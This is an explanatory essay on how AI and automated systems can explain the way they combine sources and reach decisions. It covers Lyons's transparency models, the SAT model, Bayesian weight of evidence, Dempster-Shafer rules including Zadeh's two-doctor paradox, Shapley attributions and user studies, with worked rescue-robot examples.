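# Explaining How an AI System Reached Its Decision: Combined Sources, Decision Logic, and Their Effect on Users

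## What it means to explain a machine's analysis

Many automated systems reach a recommendation by combining several sources of information, such as sensors, databases, documents or human reports, and then applying some rule to the result. Engineers call the combining step information fusion. The system's decision logic is the rule, threshold or chain of steps that leads from the combined evidence to a recommendation. Analytical transparency means telling the user which sources the system uses, how it combines them, and how it then reaches a decision. The idea took shape around 2013 in American military research on human-robot teams, and it applies just as well to a language model that writes out its reasoning and cites documents.

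*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) gives the example of a robot that works out where emergencies are likely by combining satellite imagery with readings from ground sensors. Its human operator knows that the sensor network is compromised. If the operator also knows that the robot relies partly on that network to identify emergency zones, they can infer that the zones may be wrong and take over more of the navigation by hand. An operator who knows about the compromised sensors but not how the robot identifies the zones has no reason to connect the sensor problem to the map. That operator may keep trusting the whole map, or may become uneasy and reject all of it, including zones that the satellite images would support by themselves.

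The explanation does not indicate that the sensors are compromised, and the robot may be unable to detect it. The operator supplies that fact, and the explanation only shows where it belongs in the machine's analysis. How far the operator should then discount the map depends on how much weight the ground sensors carry. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) describes a similar case. A software agent shows that its plan rests on three constraints. A person with access to intelligence reports sees that the third does not matter and instructs the agent to plan on the other two. The problem in this case is what the agent counts as relevant, not a corrupted input, and the person corrects the analysis instead of taking over from it. In both cases, the person could not have intervened so precisely without knowing what went into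 the decision.

Both cases are imaginary, but a real accident had a similar structure. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam Schiphol, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that during the approach the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a height of minus 8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, therefore cut thrust as if the aircraft were in the last phase of landing. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the captain's display showed the wrong height while the first officer's showed the right one. A pilot can infer from this disagreement that one altimeter is faulty, but has to know which altimeter feeds the autothrottle to predict what the engines will do. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009) has a chapter on automation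 training and "buggy mental models", with a section on the autothrottle in the airplane manuals. The accident shows that the link between one source and one automatic action can matter a great deal, though it does not prove that a better explanation would have saved the aircraft.

### What a robot should convey about itself

Researchers had used the word "transparency" before 2013, but Lyons found that they used it narrowly. In one study it meant that the user understood why a robot had behaved unexpectedly, in another that the user knew how reliable a system was, and in a third that the user knew when a system tended to make errors. He thought each of these was worthwhile but insufficient, so he proposed a broader scheme. Part of it covers what the robot should convey about its human partner (who is responsible for which task, and whether the person is tired or overloaded). The larger part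 covers what the robot should convey about itself, which he divides into four "models", or bodies of information that the user needs.

The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the broad principles by which it deals with people, including whether and when it might override a human command. The task model covers the robot's current goal, its progress, its capabilities under present conditions, and its errors. Lyons illustrates this with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but if the robot is supposed to be returning to base, the hovering suggests a malfunction. The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time pressure, so the operator can tell, for instance, that a robot's sensors are less effective because it has been forced to fly higher.

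The satellite example belongs to the last model, the analytical model. Lyons defines its content as "the underlying analytical principles used by the robot to make decisions". He treats it separately because such systems process more data than a person can, so non-specialists easily lose track of how the analysis works. He expects the information to be most useful when the right course of action is very uncertain.

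Later restatements change the definition slightly. Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, refer to "the decision logic used by the robot to initiate action". Read strictly, this covers only what happens after the sources are combined. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, takes the analytical model to include both the rationale for the robot's behaviour and some understanding of how the technology is programmed. The original example fairly clearly supports including the sources and how they are combined, because the operator there needs to know both. Knowing the final rule alone would not help, and the operator does not need to read code.

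Lyons also calls the analytical model "very much a knowledge-based component". An operator can learn in a classroom that a robot fuses satellite and ground data, because this does not change from one minute to the next. Lyons proposes training about the system for the intentional and analytical models, and exercises and work alongside the robot for the task and environment models. The interface can also present analytical information, but he warns that too much of it, or an unintuitive display, may confuse and frustrate people.

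He also concludes that novices' reactions to a robot may be a poor guide to how trained operators would react. Many studies test novices in a short session, and novices lack a trained operator's background. This caution applies to a large share of the experiments on explanation.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), an influential review of why people use automation badly, Lee and See advise designers to teach operators the mechanisms that govern a system's behaviour. They also suggest showing the system's intermediate results in a form that operators can follow, and simplifying its algorithms. The best-performing algorithm may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and Lee and See think a simpler, less capable system would sometimes be the better choice because people would know when to depend on it. They leave open how far training and good displays could remove the need to give up capability.

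### The system in general and the case in hand

A user might want an explanation of how the system decides in general, or of why it decided a particular case as it did. Lyons and Havig address both. They say human collaborators need to understand the system's logic tree, the branching set of conditions that leads to one action or another. They also imagine an operator who expects a vehicle at location A and finds it at location C. For that situation, they recommend a quick debrief like the one a soldier gives a commanding officer, covering when the mission changed, why, and what the change accomplished, with details afterwards if the operator needs them.

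Neither kind of explanation replaces the other. Suppose Lyons's robot marks five emergency zones. An operator who knows in general how the robot fuses its data knows that all five are open to doubt. An explanation of each case might show that three zones appear plainly in the satellite images and only two depend on the ground sensors, which is far more useful to someone who has to send out rescue teams within ten minutes. But explanations of cases usually accompany something the system has produced. If tampered sensors have stopped reporting and the robot has therefore failed to mark a sixth zone, there is no recommendation to explain. Only an operator who knows in general what the robot depends on would think to look for the missing zone.

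A system's status, confidence and past reliability also differ from explanations, although displays often show them together. Lee and See distinguish information about a system's performance (what it does, and how reliably), its process (how it operates) and its purpose (why it was built). Analytical transparency concerns process. The following messages, invented for Lyons's robot, show how much the difference matters once the operator has reason to doubt the ground sensors.

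| Message on the operator's screen | Kind of information | Its use when the ground sensors are suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency zones combine satellite images and ground sensor readings | Explanation of the system in general | Every zone needs a second look |
| Zone 3 marked on ground sensor readings; satellite image shows no damage | Explanation of this case | Zone 3 is doubtful, others may stand |
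| Flying to zone 3, arrival in six minutes | Status | None, as regards the sensors |
| Confidence in zone 3: 90 percent | Confidence | Possibly misleading, since false readings may have produced the figure |
| Correct in 19 of the last 20 missions | Past reliability | Little, if the sensors were sound on those missions |

Reliability figures may be all that a busy operator needs in ordinary conditions, and Lyons cites work in which they helped people judge when to depend on a system. The categories also overlap. As Lee and See point out, people infer how a system works from watching how it performs, and use what they know about how it works to estimate how it will perform. Reliability figures are less helpful when conditions change, because a track record describes only the conditions in which the system was used. Someone who has only the track record cannot tell which changes will make the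 system less reliable.

### The SAT model

A year after Lyons's paper, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model that many later experiments draw on. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* starts from situation awareness, a standard concept in the study of pilots and other operators. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three parts: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model sets out what a machine's interface should provide to support each part.

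At level 1, which Chen and colleagues describe as the "what", the operator sees the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2, the "why", adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considers when planning them. Level 3 gives projected outcomes, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty about the projection.

Analytical transparency belongs at Level 2. One of their illustrations, borrowed from a design for supervising several unmanned vehicles, shows that a simple display may be enough to provide it. Vehicles that can reach the target sooner have larger icons, and each icon's opacity varies with how well the vehicle's equipment suits the mission. An operator who wonders why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle can see at a glance that that vehicle lacks the right equipment.

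Level 2 does not exactly match Lyons's analytical model. Chen and colleagues include fuel limits, no-fly zones and past performance in level 2, but Lyons would put some of these under task or environment. A level 2 display may also explain only the current case, as the icons do, without showing the operator how the agent generally weighs speed against equipment. An experiment that finds some benefit from "level 2 information" may therefore not have tested an explanation of how a system combines its sources.

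In Endsley's account each stage builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues say that the levels of transparency need not, despite their numbering. They say that an operator short of time may do well enough with the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. The reasoning should therefore be displayed only if it is useful enough to the operator, and the experiments that add the levels to a display one at a time are in part a test of whether it is.

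### Understanding, workload, trust and reliance

To judge whether an explanation has earned its place one has to keep apart several effects that it may have on the user.

A user understands an AI system when they can predict what it will do, say what would change its output, or find its errors. A person can feel that they understand the system without being able to do any of these things.

Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate it, by timing them, by giving them a second task and seeing how much their performance on it suffers, or by recording physical signs.

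Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The other widely used definition, by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, proposes that people form this intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. Questionnaires usually try to measure the attitude.

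Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. Papers use the term "reliance" differently. Chen and colleagues, for example, say that an operator who consults only the agent shows high reliance, and they call following its suggestions "compliance".

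A good explanation does not necessarily raise trust. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect it to, since a person who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. In Lyons's example, the better-informed operator trusts the map less than the other operator does, and is right to. A study that reports higher trust after an explanation therefore shows that the explanation did some good only if it also shows that the system deserved the trust.

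Less attention goes to the effort an explanation demands of users, who must read it, interpret it and fit it together with everything else on the display. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information shown, though they think a system can offset some of the increase by doing calculations the operator would otherwise have to do. Lyons and Havig observe that irrelevant or excessive information can leave people more uncertain than before. Trust is an alternative to explanation, since Lee and See regard it as what guides people when a complete understanding of the automation is impractical, as it often is. An explanation is therefore worthwhile only if it improves what people understand, and what they then do, by enough to justify the effort of taking it in. It seems worthwhile for the operator with the compromised sensors, because the useful fact fits in one sentence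 and a training course can supply it long before the mission. The benefit is much less obvious for somebody who supervises a dozen vehicles at once, each with its own reasons on the screen.

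## How sources are combined, and how the combination can be explained

Probability theory defines exactly what weight the ground sensors carry in the robot's map of emergency zones. A system that combines its sources by the ordinary rules of probability can show its whole calculation as a short column of figures. Many systems use other rules, and in a neural network nobody has written a rule down. Such a calculation is still a useful standard for judging what explanations of those systems leave out.

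### The weight of evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h in the light of evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The same equation holds for "not h". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(e), which is often hard to estimate, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(h | e) / P(not h | e) = [P(h) / P(not h)] × [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds after the evidence is considered. The right side is the prior odds, or the odds before the evidence is considered, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if h is true than if h is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds.

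The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea to Charles Peirce in 1878 and credit Good with popularising it. Good preferred this measure because, up to a constant, it is the only function with a short list of desirable properties, which *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) sets out. One of them is that the weights of successive pieces of evidence can be added together.

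Suppose that Lyons's robot works as follows (the numbers are invented). One zone in ten has an emergency. The satellite image shows damage, which is four times as common in zones with an emergency as in zones without one. Two ground sensors each give a signal that is three times as common in emergencies.

| Entry | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | −3.17 | 10 percent |
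| Satellite image shows damage | 4 | +2.00 | 31 percent |
| Ground sensor A signals | 3 | +1.58 | 57 percent |
| Ground sensor B signals | 3 | +1.58 | 80 percent |
| Total | 36 | 2.00 | 80 percent |

The total of 2 bits means the odds of an emergency are 4 to 1, or 80 percent. An operator can see from the column that the two ground sensors together count for more than the satellite image, and that without the sensors an emergency would be less likely than not.

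David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones used a layout of this kind in 1984, in a system for diagnosing dyspepsia in Glasgow. A table showed the doctor which findings supported the conclusion and which conflicted with it, according to *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993). Other researchers later called such a table an evidence balance sheet. *Making better decisions* (Seymour, Green and Vaz, 1990) used the scoring method behind the table to predict which elderly patients would develop respiratory complications after surgery.

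The prior needs its own line in the table. The three readings multiply the odds by 36, and an operator who mistook that figure for the odds of an emergency would put the probability at 97 percent. Even experts often neglect base rates, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues object that many tools for explaining machine learning do not display the prior. Their own tool shows it separately. They interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who used the tool on a practical task. Most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability. A rescue coordinator may therefore need something plainer, such as "nine zones in ten have no emergency".

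A balance sheet also becomes unreadable when it has hundreds of lines. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest grouping related inputs and ruling out alternatives in stages. A diagnostic system might first explain why an illness is viral rather than bacterial, then why it is one virus rather than another.

### Reliability, dependence and conflict

An explanation that named only the satellite and the two ground sensors would be true in every situation below, even though the correct probability ranges from 20 to 80 percent.

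If the operator knows that both ground sensors are compromised, their signals no longer count as evidence. Their likelihood ratios become 1, their weights become 0, and the probability falls to 31 percent. The operator can calculate this by hand if the display shows the weights.

More often the operator only suspects a fault. Suppose a working sensor signals in 60 percent of zones with an emergency and 20 percent of zones without one, while a compromised sensor signals everywhere. If there is an even chance that the sensor is compromised, the probability of a signal is 80 percent in an emergency and 60 percent otherwise, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.33. If both sensors signal and each may have been compromised independently, the probability of an emergency is 44 percent. If an attacker would have compromised both or neither, it is 37 percent, because the second signal then gives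 little information about whether the first is genuine.

Doubt about a reporter also limits how strong any single report can be as evidence. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, compares one very strong piece of evidence with several weaker ones that should have the same combined strength. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a witness would make the same report whatever the truth. A report from that witness can multiply the odds by at most 100, even if the reported fact would multiply them by 100,000 were it certain. Five facts that each multiply the odds by 10 would also multiply them by 100,000 in total if all five were certain. If each is reported by a different witness with the same 1 percent doubt, the total falls only to about 65,000, as long as the witnesses' errors are independent.

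Adding the column of weights gives the correct total only if, once we know whether there is an emergency, knowing one reading doesn't help us predict the others. Suppose sensor B has no detector of its own and repeats the signal from sensor A. Its signal adds no evidence, and the right probability is 57 percent. In general, the combined weight of two pieces of evidence is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first, and here the second term is 0.

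Designers have handled dependence between findings in different ways. *Experiments Using Belief Functions and Weights of Evidence* describes an early medical system that ranked the findings, kept the best one, and discarded every finding that failed a statistical test of independence from it. The system then repeated the process with the remaining findings. This prevents double counting but loses information, because a discarded finding may only partly overlap with the one kept. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use conditional weights, which keep what each new finding adds to those already counted.

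Conditional weights depend on the order in which the sources are listed. Whichever of sensors A and B comes first gets 1.58 bits, and the other gets none. Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), note the same problem in a graphical version of the balance sheet, where a finding's importance depends on when the user entered it. A reader who does not know this may conclude that the first sensor is essential and the second useless. It would be better to group the two sensors in the display and state that they share one detector.

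When a system reports only a total, users may not see that its sources conflict. Suppose both ground sensors signal but the satellite image shows an undamaged area, with a likelihood ratio of one quarter. The sum is −3.17 − 2 + 3.17 = −2 bits, or 20 percent. A zone with no ground sensors and only a faint sign of damage on the satellite image, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, also comes to 20 percent.

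The operator should treat these two zones differently. In the zone with conflicting sources, either the image or the pair of sensors is misleading, and it is worth finding out which. The probability rises to 50 percent if the image is out of date and falls to 3 percent if the sensors are faulty. The other zone has no such disagreement to investigate.

### Dempster-Shafer combination and Zadeh's two doctors

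The Bayesian calculation needs a probability for the evidence under each hypothesis, but a source may not support such precise numbers. For example, a sonar operator may be sure of hearing a submarine but have no idea which class it belongs to. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, allows for this. Each source distributes a total "mass" of 1 over hypotheses and sets of hypotheses, so it can put 0.7 on "some submarine" without dividing that among the classes. Any uncommitted mass goes to the set of all hypotheses, which amounts to "don't know". *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues, 2025) lists the theory among the widely used techniques for fusing images.

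Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass from one by every mass from the other. Each product goes to the overlap between the two sets those masses were assigned to. If the sets don't overlap, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the total conflict, K, and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K so that they add up to 1.

Suppose satellite data give 0.6 to "damage" and 0.4 to "don't know", while a ground sensor gives 0.5 to "no damage" and 0.5 to "don't know". The conflict is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The products for "damage", "no damage" and "don't know" are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing each by the remaining 0.7 gives 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. The result is reasonable, but a reader can't tell from it that the sources disagreed.

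Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, gave an example in which Dempster's rule of combination produces an absurd result. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works through the arithmetic. The doctors overlap only on the tumour, which gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 is conflict. The rule removes the conflict by dividing by 1 − 0.9999 = 0.0001, which raises the tumour's value to 1. The combined result is therefore certainty that the patient has a tumour, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

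Defenders of the rule reply that the example violates the rule's assumptions. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) takes this view and describes several modified rules for sources that are unreliable or strongly contradict each other. If both doctors are fully reliable, the tumour is the only possible diagnosis, because the second doctor gave meningitis no mass and the first gave concussion none. Treating the doctors' figures as probabilities and multiplying them in the Bayesian way gives the same result, so the problem is not specific to Dempster-Shafer theory.

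Rolf Haenni offered another defence, that the three diseases might not exclude one another. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, replies that it is easy to choose hypotheses that do, and that the odd result still occurs. It also objects that the output does not depend on the size of the small masses. Whether the doctors assigned a tumour 0.3 or one in a million, Dempster's rule would give it 1.

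The first defence seems mathematically right, but it strengthens the practical lesson. The certainty comes entirely from the two zeros. If the system discounts each doctor by 1 percent, moving that share of the mass to "don't know", the belief in a tumour falls from 1 to 0.015. The table shows the result for Zadeh's doctors under this and other methods.

| Treatment | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Unassigned or conflict |
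|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule after a 1 percent discount | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Dempster's rule after a 20 percent discount | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.009 | 0.111 |
| Conflict moved to "don't know" (Yager) | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Conflict kept on display (Smets) | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Conflict shared out in proportion (PCR5) | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | 0 |

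Yager's and Smets's rules give the same figures here, but the last column has a different meaning for each. Yager's rule treats conflicting evidence as no evidence, while Smets's rule keeps the conflict as a separate quantity that a user can inspect. *An Introduction to the DSm Theory* has a less extreme example in which Dempster's rule gives one hypothesis a mass of 1, while Smets's rule gives it 0.28 and shows a conflict of 0.72.

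PCR5 returns each piece of conflict to the hypotheses that caused it. *Design of a Framework to Facilitate Decisions Using Information Fusion* (Abo Neama, Ismail and colleagues, 2013) applies the rule to Arabic and foreign documents about which country was secretly mediating a dispute. One set assigned 0.51 to country E, the other assigned 0.48 to country G, and the rule divided the resulting conflict of 0.245 between the two countries in that ratio. The answers look sensible, but the final figures no longer show that the sources conflicted.

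Some supporters of Dempster's rule say that users should check the level of conflict before trusting the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that no theory specifies beforehand how much conflict is too much. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) discusses a different two-doctor case that poses a worse problem for this advice, because one doctor's opinion has no effect on the result whether the conflict is high or low.

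An invented version shows how this can happen. Doctor 1 puts 0.7 on meningitis and 0.3 on "meningitis or concussion". Doctor 2 puts 0.1 on a tumour, 0.6 on "meningitis or concussion", and 0.3 on "don't know". The conflict is only 0.1, and after the division the result matches doctor 1's opinion exactly. The result would be the same if doctor 2 raised the mass on a tumour to 0.6 and reduced the other two masses to compensate. A check for high conflict would not flag the first version, so an explanation would need to include an explicit statement that removing doctor 2 changes nothing.

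*Resolving Zadehs Paradox* proposes using possibility theory instead, and assesses each hypothesis source by source without mechanically merging the evidence. This avoids false certainty about the tumour, but someone still has to decide how to handle the two doctors' disagreement. "Both doctors' reports, combined" accurately describes every row in the table, so to understand the output, the user needs to know the sources, the combination rule, and how much conflict the rule has dealt with.

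### Horizon, a sonar aid with an explanation facility

*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 1997) describes Horizon, a prototype meant for submarine sonar teams, who have to identify a vessel from machinery tones, radar emissions, brief periscope sightings and intelligence reports. These sources describe different things, so Horizon stores each in its own terms and uses lookup tables to relate them. For example, an Oberon-class submarine has two diesel engines and one shaft, so evidence about a vessel's engines is also evidence about its class.

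The operator chooses which pieces of evidence to fuse. Before fusing them, Horizon can discount each piece according to the user's confidence in its source, by 0 percent for "certain", 20 percent for "probable" and 40 percent for "possible". Mansell introduced this discounting partly to avoid Zadeh's problem. He also thought it would limit personal bias, because in his experience naval personnel overstated their numerical beliefs but were cautious about how far they trusted those numbers.

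Horizon has a separate fusion rule for dependent evidence, such as two intelligence reports that quote the same informant. However, the operator has to recognise the dependence, and Mansell admits that this is difficult when nobody knows what a report is based on.

After fusing the evidence, Horizon computes how much information each piece contributed. This measure is additive under the unnormalised form of Dempster's rule, much as Good's weights are under Bayes' rule. The screen highlights the most influential links, and a text window names the most and least influential pieces of evidence. In Mansell's example, an eyewitness report had the greatest effect on the conclusion. An operator who doubts the eyewitness can discount or remove the report and recalculate.

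This is close to what Lyons's operator needs, and it came sixteen years before his paper. The user learns which source the conclusion depends on, adds a fact about that source, and sees the effect. But the measure of information is large for any source that strongly favours one hypothesis, whichever one that is, so a highlighted link does not by itself show whether the source supported the conclusion.

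When Horizon uses Smets's method, it assigns conflicting evidence to a proposition called "unknown", which would also give an operator trouble. Mansell suggests training users to read a high value for "unknown" as a sign of conflicting evidence, a vessel missing from the database, or a vessel disguising its signature. A submarine commander would presumably react differently to each of these.

He also observes that automatic discounting may leave the result inconclusive, and suggests training operators to repeat the fusion without discounting when that happens. This seems unwise, because operators would be ignoring doubts about the sources in exactly the cases where those doubts affect the result.

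Mansell tested Horizon only on a limited set of synthetic data, so his paper is evidence that engineers could build such a facility, but not that sonar teams would use it well.

Military researchers later generalised the idea of letting the user correct the analysis. In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, Preece and Cerutti (2019) consider networks in which allies share sensors, software and human reports, and a decision-maker may be relying on someone else's unfamiliar equipment. They want such systems to have "tellability" as well as explainability, so that a person with local knowledge can give the system a fact it lacks. Horizon's option to remove a source and recalculate is a simple form of tellability.

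### Learned fusion

A neural network that learns from satellite images and sensor readings together has many internal weights, but none of them specifies how much a source counts. The network may respond to a faint pattern in the image only when a ground sensor signals, and this dependence is not listed anywhere inside it. An explanation has to come from experiments on the network's outputs.

A model might instead estimate likelihood ratios. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out that these can be treated as weights of evidence only if they are calibrated. With calibrated ratios, readings assigned a ratio of 4 occur four times as often in emergencies as in non-emergencies. Without calibration, the display shows how strongly the model responds to the evidence, which may differ from how strong the evidence is.

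The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a popular way to divide an output among its inputs. It became common in machine learning after Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published their SHAP method in 2017. If sources are added one at a time, how much each one changes the output depends on the order, so a source's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the output with every source and the output with none.

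With two sources there are only two orders. If v(1) is the output with source 1 alone, v(2) the output with source 2 alone, v(1,2) the output with both and v(0) the output with neither, the value of source 1 is

½ × [v(1) − v(0)] + ½ × [v(1,2) − v(2)]

When weights depend on order, one of the two duplicate sensors gets 1.58 bits and the other gets 0. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders and gives each sensor 0.79 bits, which is fair because they are identical. But the average doesn't show that either sensor could fail without any effect. The invented cases below show how much information an average can leave out.

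| How the sources work together | Neither source | One source | Both sources | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is useless without the other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | +0.7 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Each duplicates the other | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.35 | −0.7 |

An explanation based on Shapley values credits the satellite and the ground sensors with 0.35 each in every row. Suppose the operator learns that the ground sensors are compromised. If each source is useless without the other, the output without the sensors is 0.1 and there is no longer a reason to send a team. If the contributions add, the output is 0.45 and the decision is difficult. If the sources are duplicates, the output is still 0.8 and the team should go. The attribution is correct by its own definition in all three cases, but the operator cannot determine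 from it which case applies.

The last column of the table adds an interaction measure, which is the joint effect of two sources minus their separate effects. It is positive when the sources need each other and negative when they overlap. In the row where the sources need each other, for instance, the joint effect is 0.7 and each separate effect is 0, so the measure is 0.7. With more than two sources, the measure averages over the presence and absence of the others, and three or more sources may also interact. The number of combinations doubles with each additional source, so an exact calculation for ten sources requires 1,024 outputs. Few users could read the full result, so a display would have to pick out the largest interactions.

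The scale used to measure each source's contribution also affects the result. In the worked emergency case, the Shapley values in bits are the weights already given, 2 for the satellite and 1.58 for each sensor, and there is no interaction. If the probability is divided up instead, the satellite gets about 28 percentage points and each sensor about 21. Interactions then appear because the same number of bits moves a probability of 50 percent further than one of 80 percent. An "interaction" reported between two sources may therefore be only a result of measuring contributions in probability.

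Removal tests are more direct. The tester deletes a source, runs the system again, and reports the new output, which the table shows in the column for one source. Suermondt's INSITE program did something similar for Bayesian networks in the early 1990s. According to Lacave and Díez, it measured a finding's influence by the effect of omitting it. When two sources duplicate each other, removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters, so the tester also has to remove both together.

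A removal test on a neural network needs some input to replace the removed source. A blank image may be unlike anything the network met in training, and the network may respond to it erratically. Training a new network without the source avoids this problem, but the results then describe a different system. Removal also does not show how far an attacker could change the map, because a compromised sensor still supplies readings. Testing that requires altering the readings instead of deleting them.

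Even good attributions do not show how the sources led to the conclusion. *a framework to explain bayesian models* accepts that general methods such as SHAP are good at picking out the evidence that matters most, but finds that they cannot show how information passes through a network of intermediate conclusions. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses Good's measure to evaluate feature-importance explanations, which score a model's inputs by their influence. The comparison needs sound estimates of the likelihoods, which are hardest to get for the complicated inputs, such as images, that lead people to use neural networks.

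### When people see the separate contributions

*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people understand a combined result better when they can see what each finding contributed. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows represent probabilistic dependence. One network in the study concerned a fictitious skin condition, with findings such as peeling skin, a genetic mutation and use of a certain sunscreen. All 124 participants saw the network and the resulting probabilities. Some also saw each finding's contribution explained in words, in colours and animations, or both.

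To handle the problem of order, the researchers defined a finding's contribution as the change it makes given all the other findings. Where findings interact, the explanation also included what the finding would contribute without the others. In their example, persistent peeling is strong evidence for the skin condition, but much weaker evidence once one knows that the patient has a mutation that also causes peeling. This explains how findings depend on each other in ordinary language, so readers don't have to interpret an interaction score.

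All three kinds of explanation helped people answer questions about a finding's impact, the interaction between findings, and the paths by which a finding had its effect. On these questions, people with explanations scored 0.21 to 0.51 marks higher per question, out of a possible 1. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because the explanations contained the answers, and Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could read them quite directly from the text. The comparison screen also didn't let users add findings and watch the probabilities change, although such software normally does. With that feature, users could have discovered some of the contributions by experiment.

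The explanations gave no detectable advantage on questions that required a further inference, such as how a new finding would change the probability. This limit matters because Lyons's operator must make this kind of inference on learning that the sensors are compromised. Nyberg and colleagues attribute the result to the short training. Most of their participants had little or no experience with Bayesian networks, and people who work with a system every day might do better.

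Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE with six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students. The participants assessed ten surgical cases, first alone and then with a Bayesian network that interpreted the monitor readings. For half of the cases, they could also ask INSITE which findings supported or opposed the network's conclusion, and by what chain of reasoning. They added a new wrong diagnosis in seven case assessments without explanations and in one with them. Their confidence rose in 19 assessments without explanations and in 31 with them.

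The researchers chose only cases in which the network's leading diagnosis was correct. A doctor who simply became more willing to agree with the computer would therefore have improved as much as one who understood how it used the evidence. Suermondt and Cooper recognise this and ask what would happen if the advice were misleading. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the analysis treats about 130 assessments by thirteen people as independent.

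Participants judged the network's model of the case too simple in 24 assessments with explanations and in 14 without, though the model was the same. This does not fit the idea that the explanations merely persuaded people. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but it is in the direction one would expect if seeing how the system combined its evidence also let the doctors notice what it had left out.

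## How the decision logic is shown

Whether to send a rescue team to a zone depends on both the chance of an emergency there and how bad each possible mistake would be. An estimated 80 percent chance of an emergency is therefore not enough to decide. Any system that recommends sending a team relies on an assumption about how bad the mistakes would be, even if its designers never wrote it down.

Suppose a needless dispatch costs 1 unit, a missed emergency costs 2, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the probability of an emergency is p, sending a team has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p), because the cost arises only when there is no emergency. Holding the team back has an expected cost of 2 × p. Sending the team is therefore cheaper when

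1 − p < 2p, which means p > 1/3.

For any pair of costs, the threshold is

cost of a needless dispatch / (cost of a needless dispatch + cost of a missed emergency).

The threshold probability of one third means odds of 1 to 2, or −1 bit on the balance sheet. The zone in the worked example totals 2 bits, which is 3 bits above the threshold. The two ground sensors supply 3.17 of those bits between them. If the operator removes them, the total falls to −1.17 bits, or 31 percent, and the system should no longer send a team.

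The other doubts about the sensors, such as a shared detector or a suspected attack, leave the probability between 37 and 57 percent, so the team should still go. The decision stays the same when the probability falls from 80 to 37 percent, but reverses if it falls further to 31 percent. An operator cannot tell from the estimate alone which changes in probability would reverse the decision, or from the recommendation alone how close the decision was to reversing.

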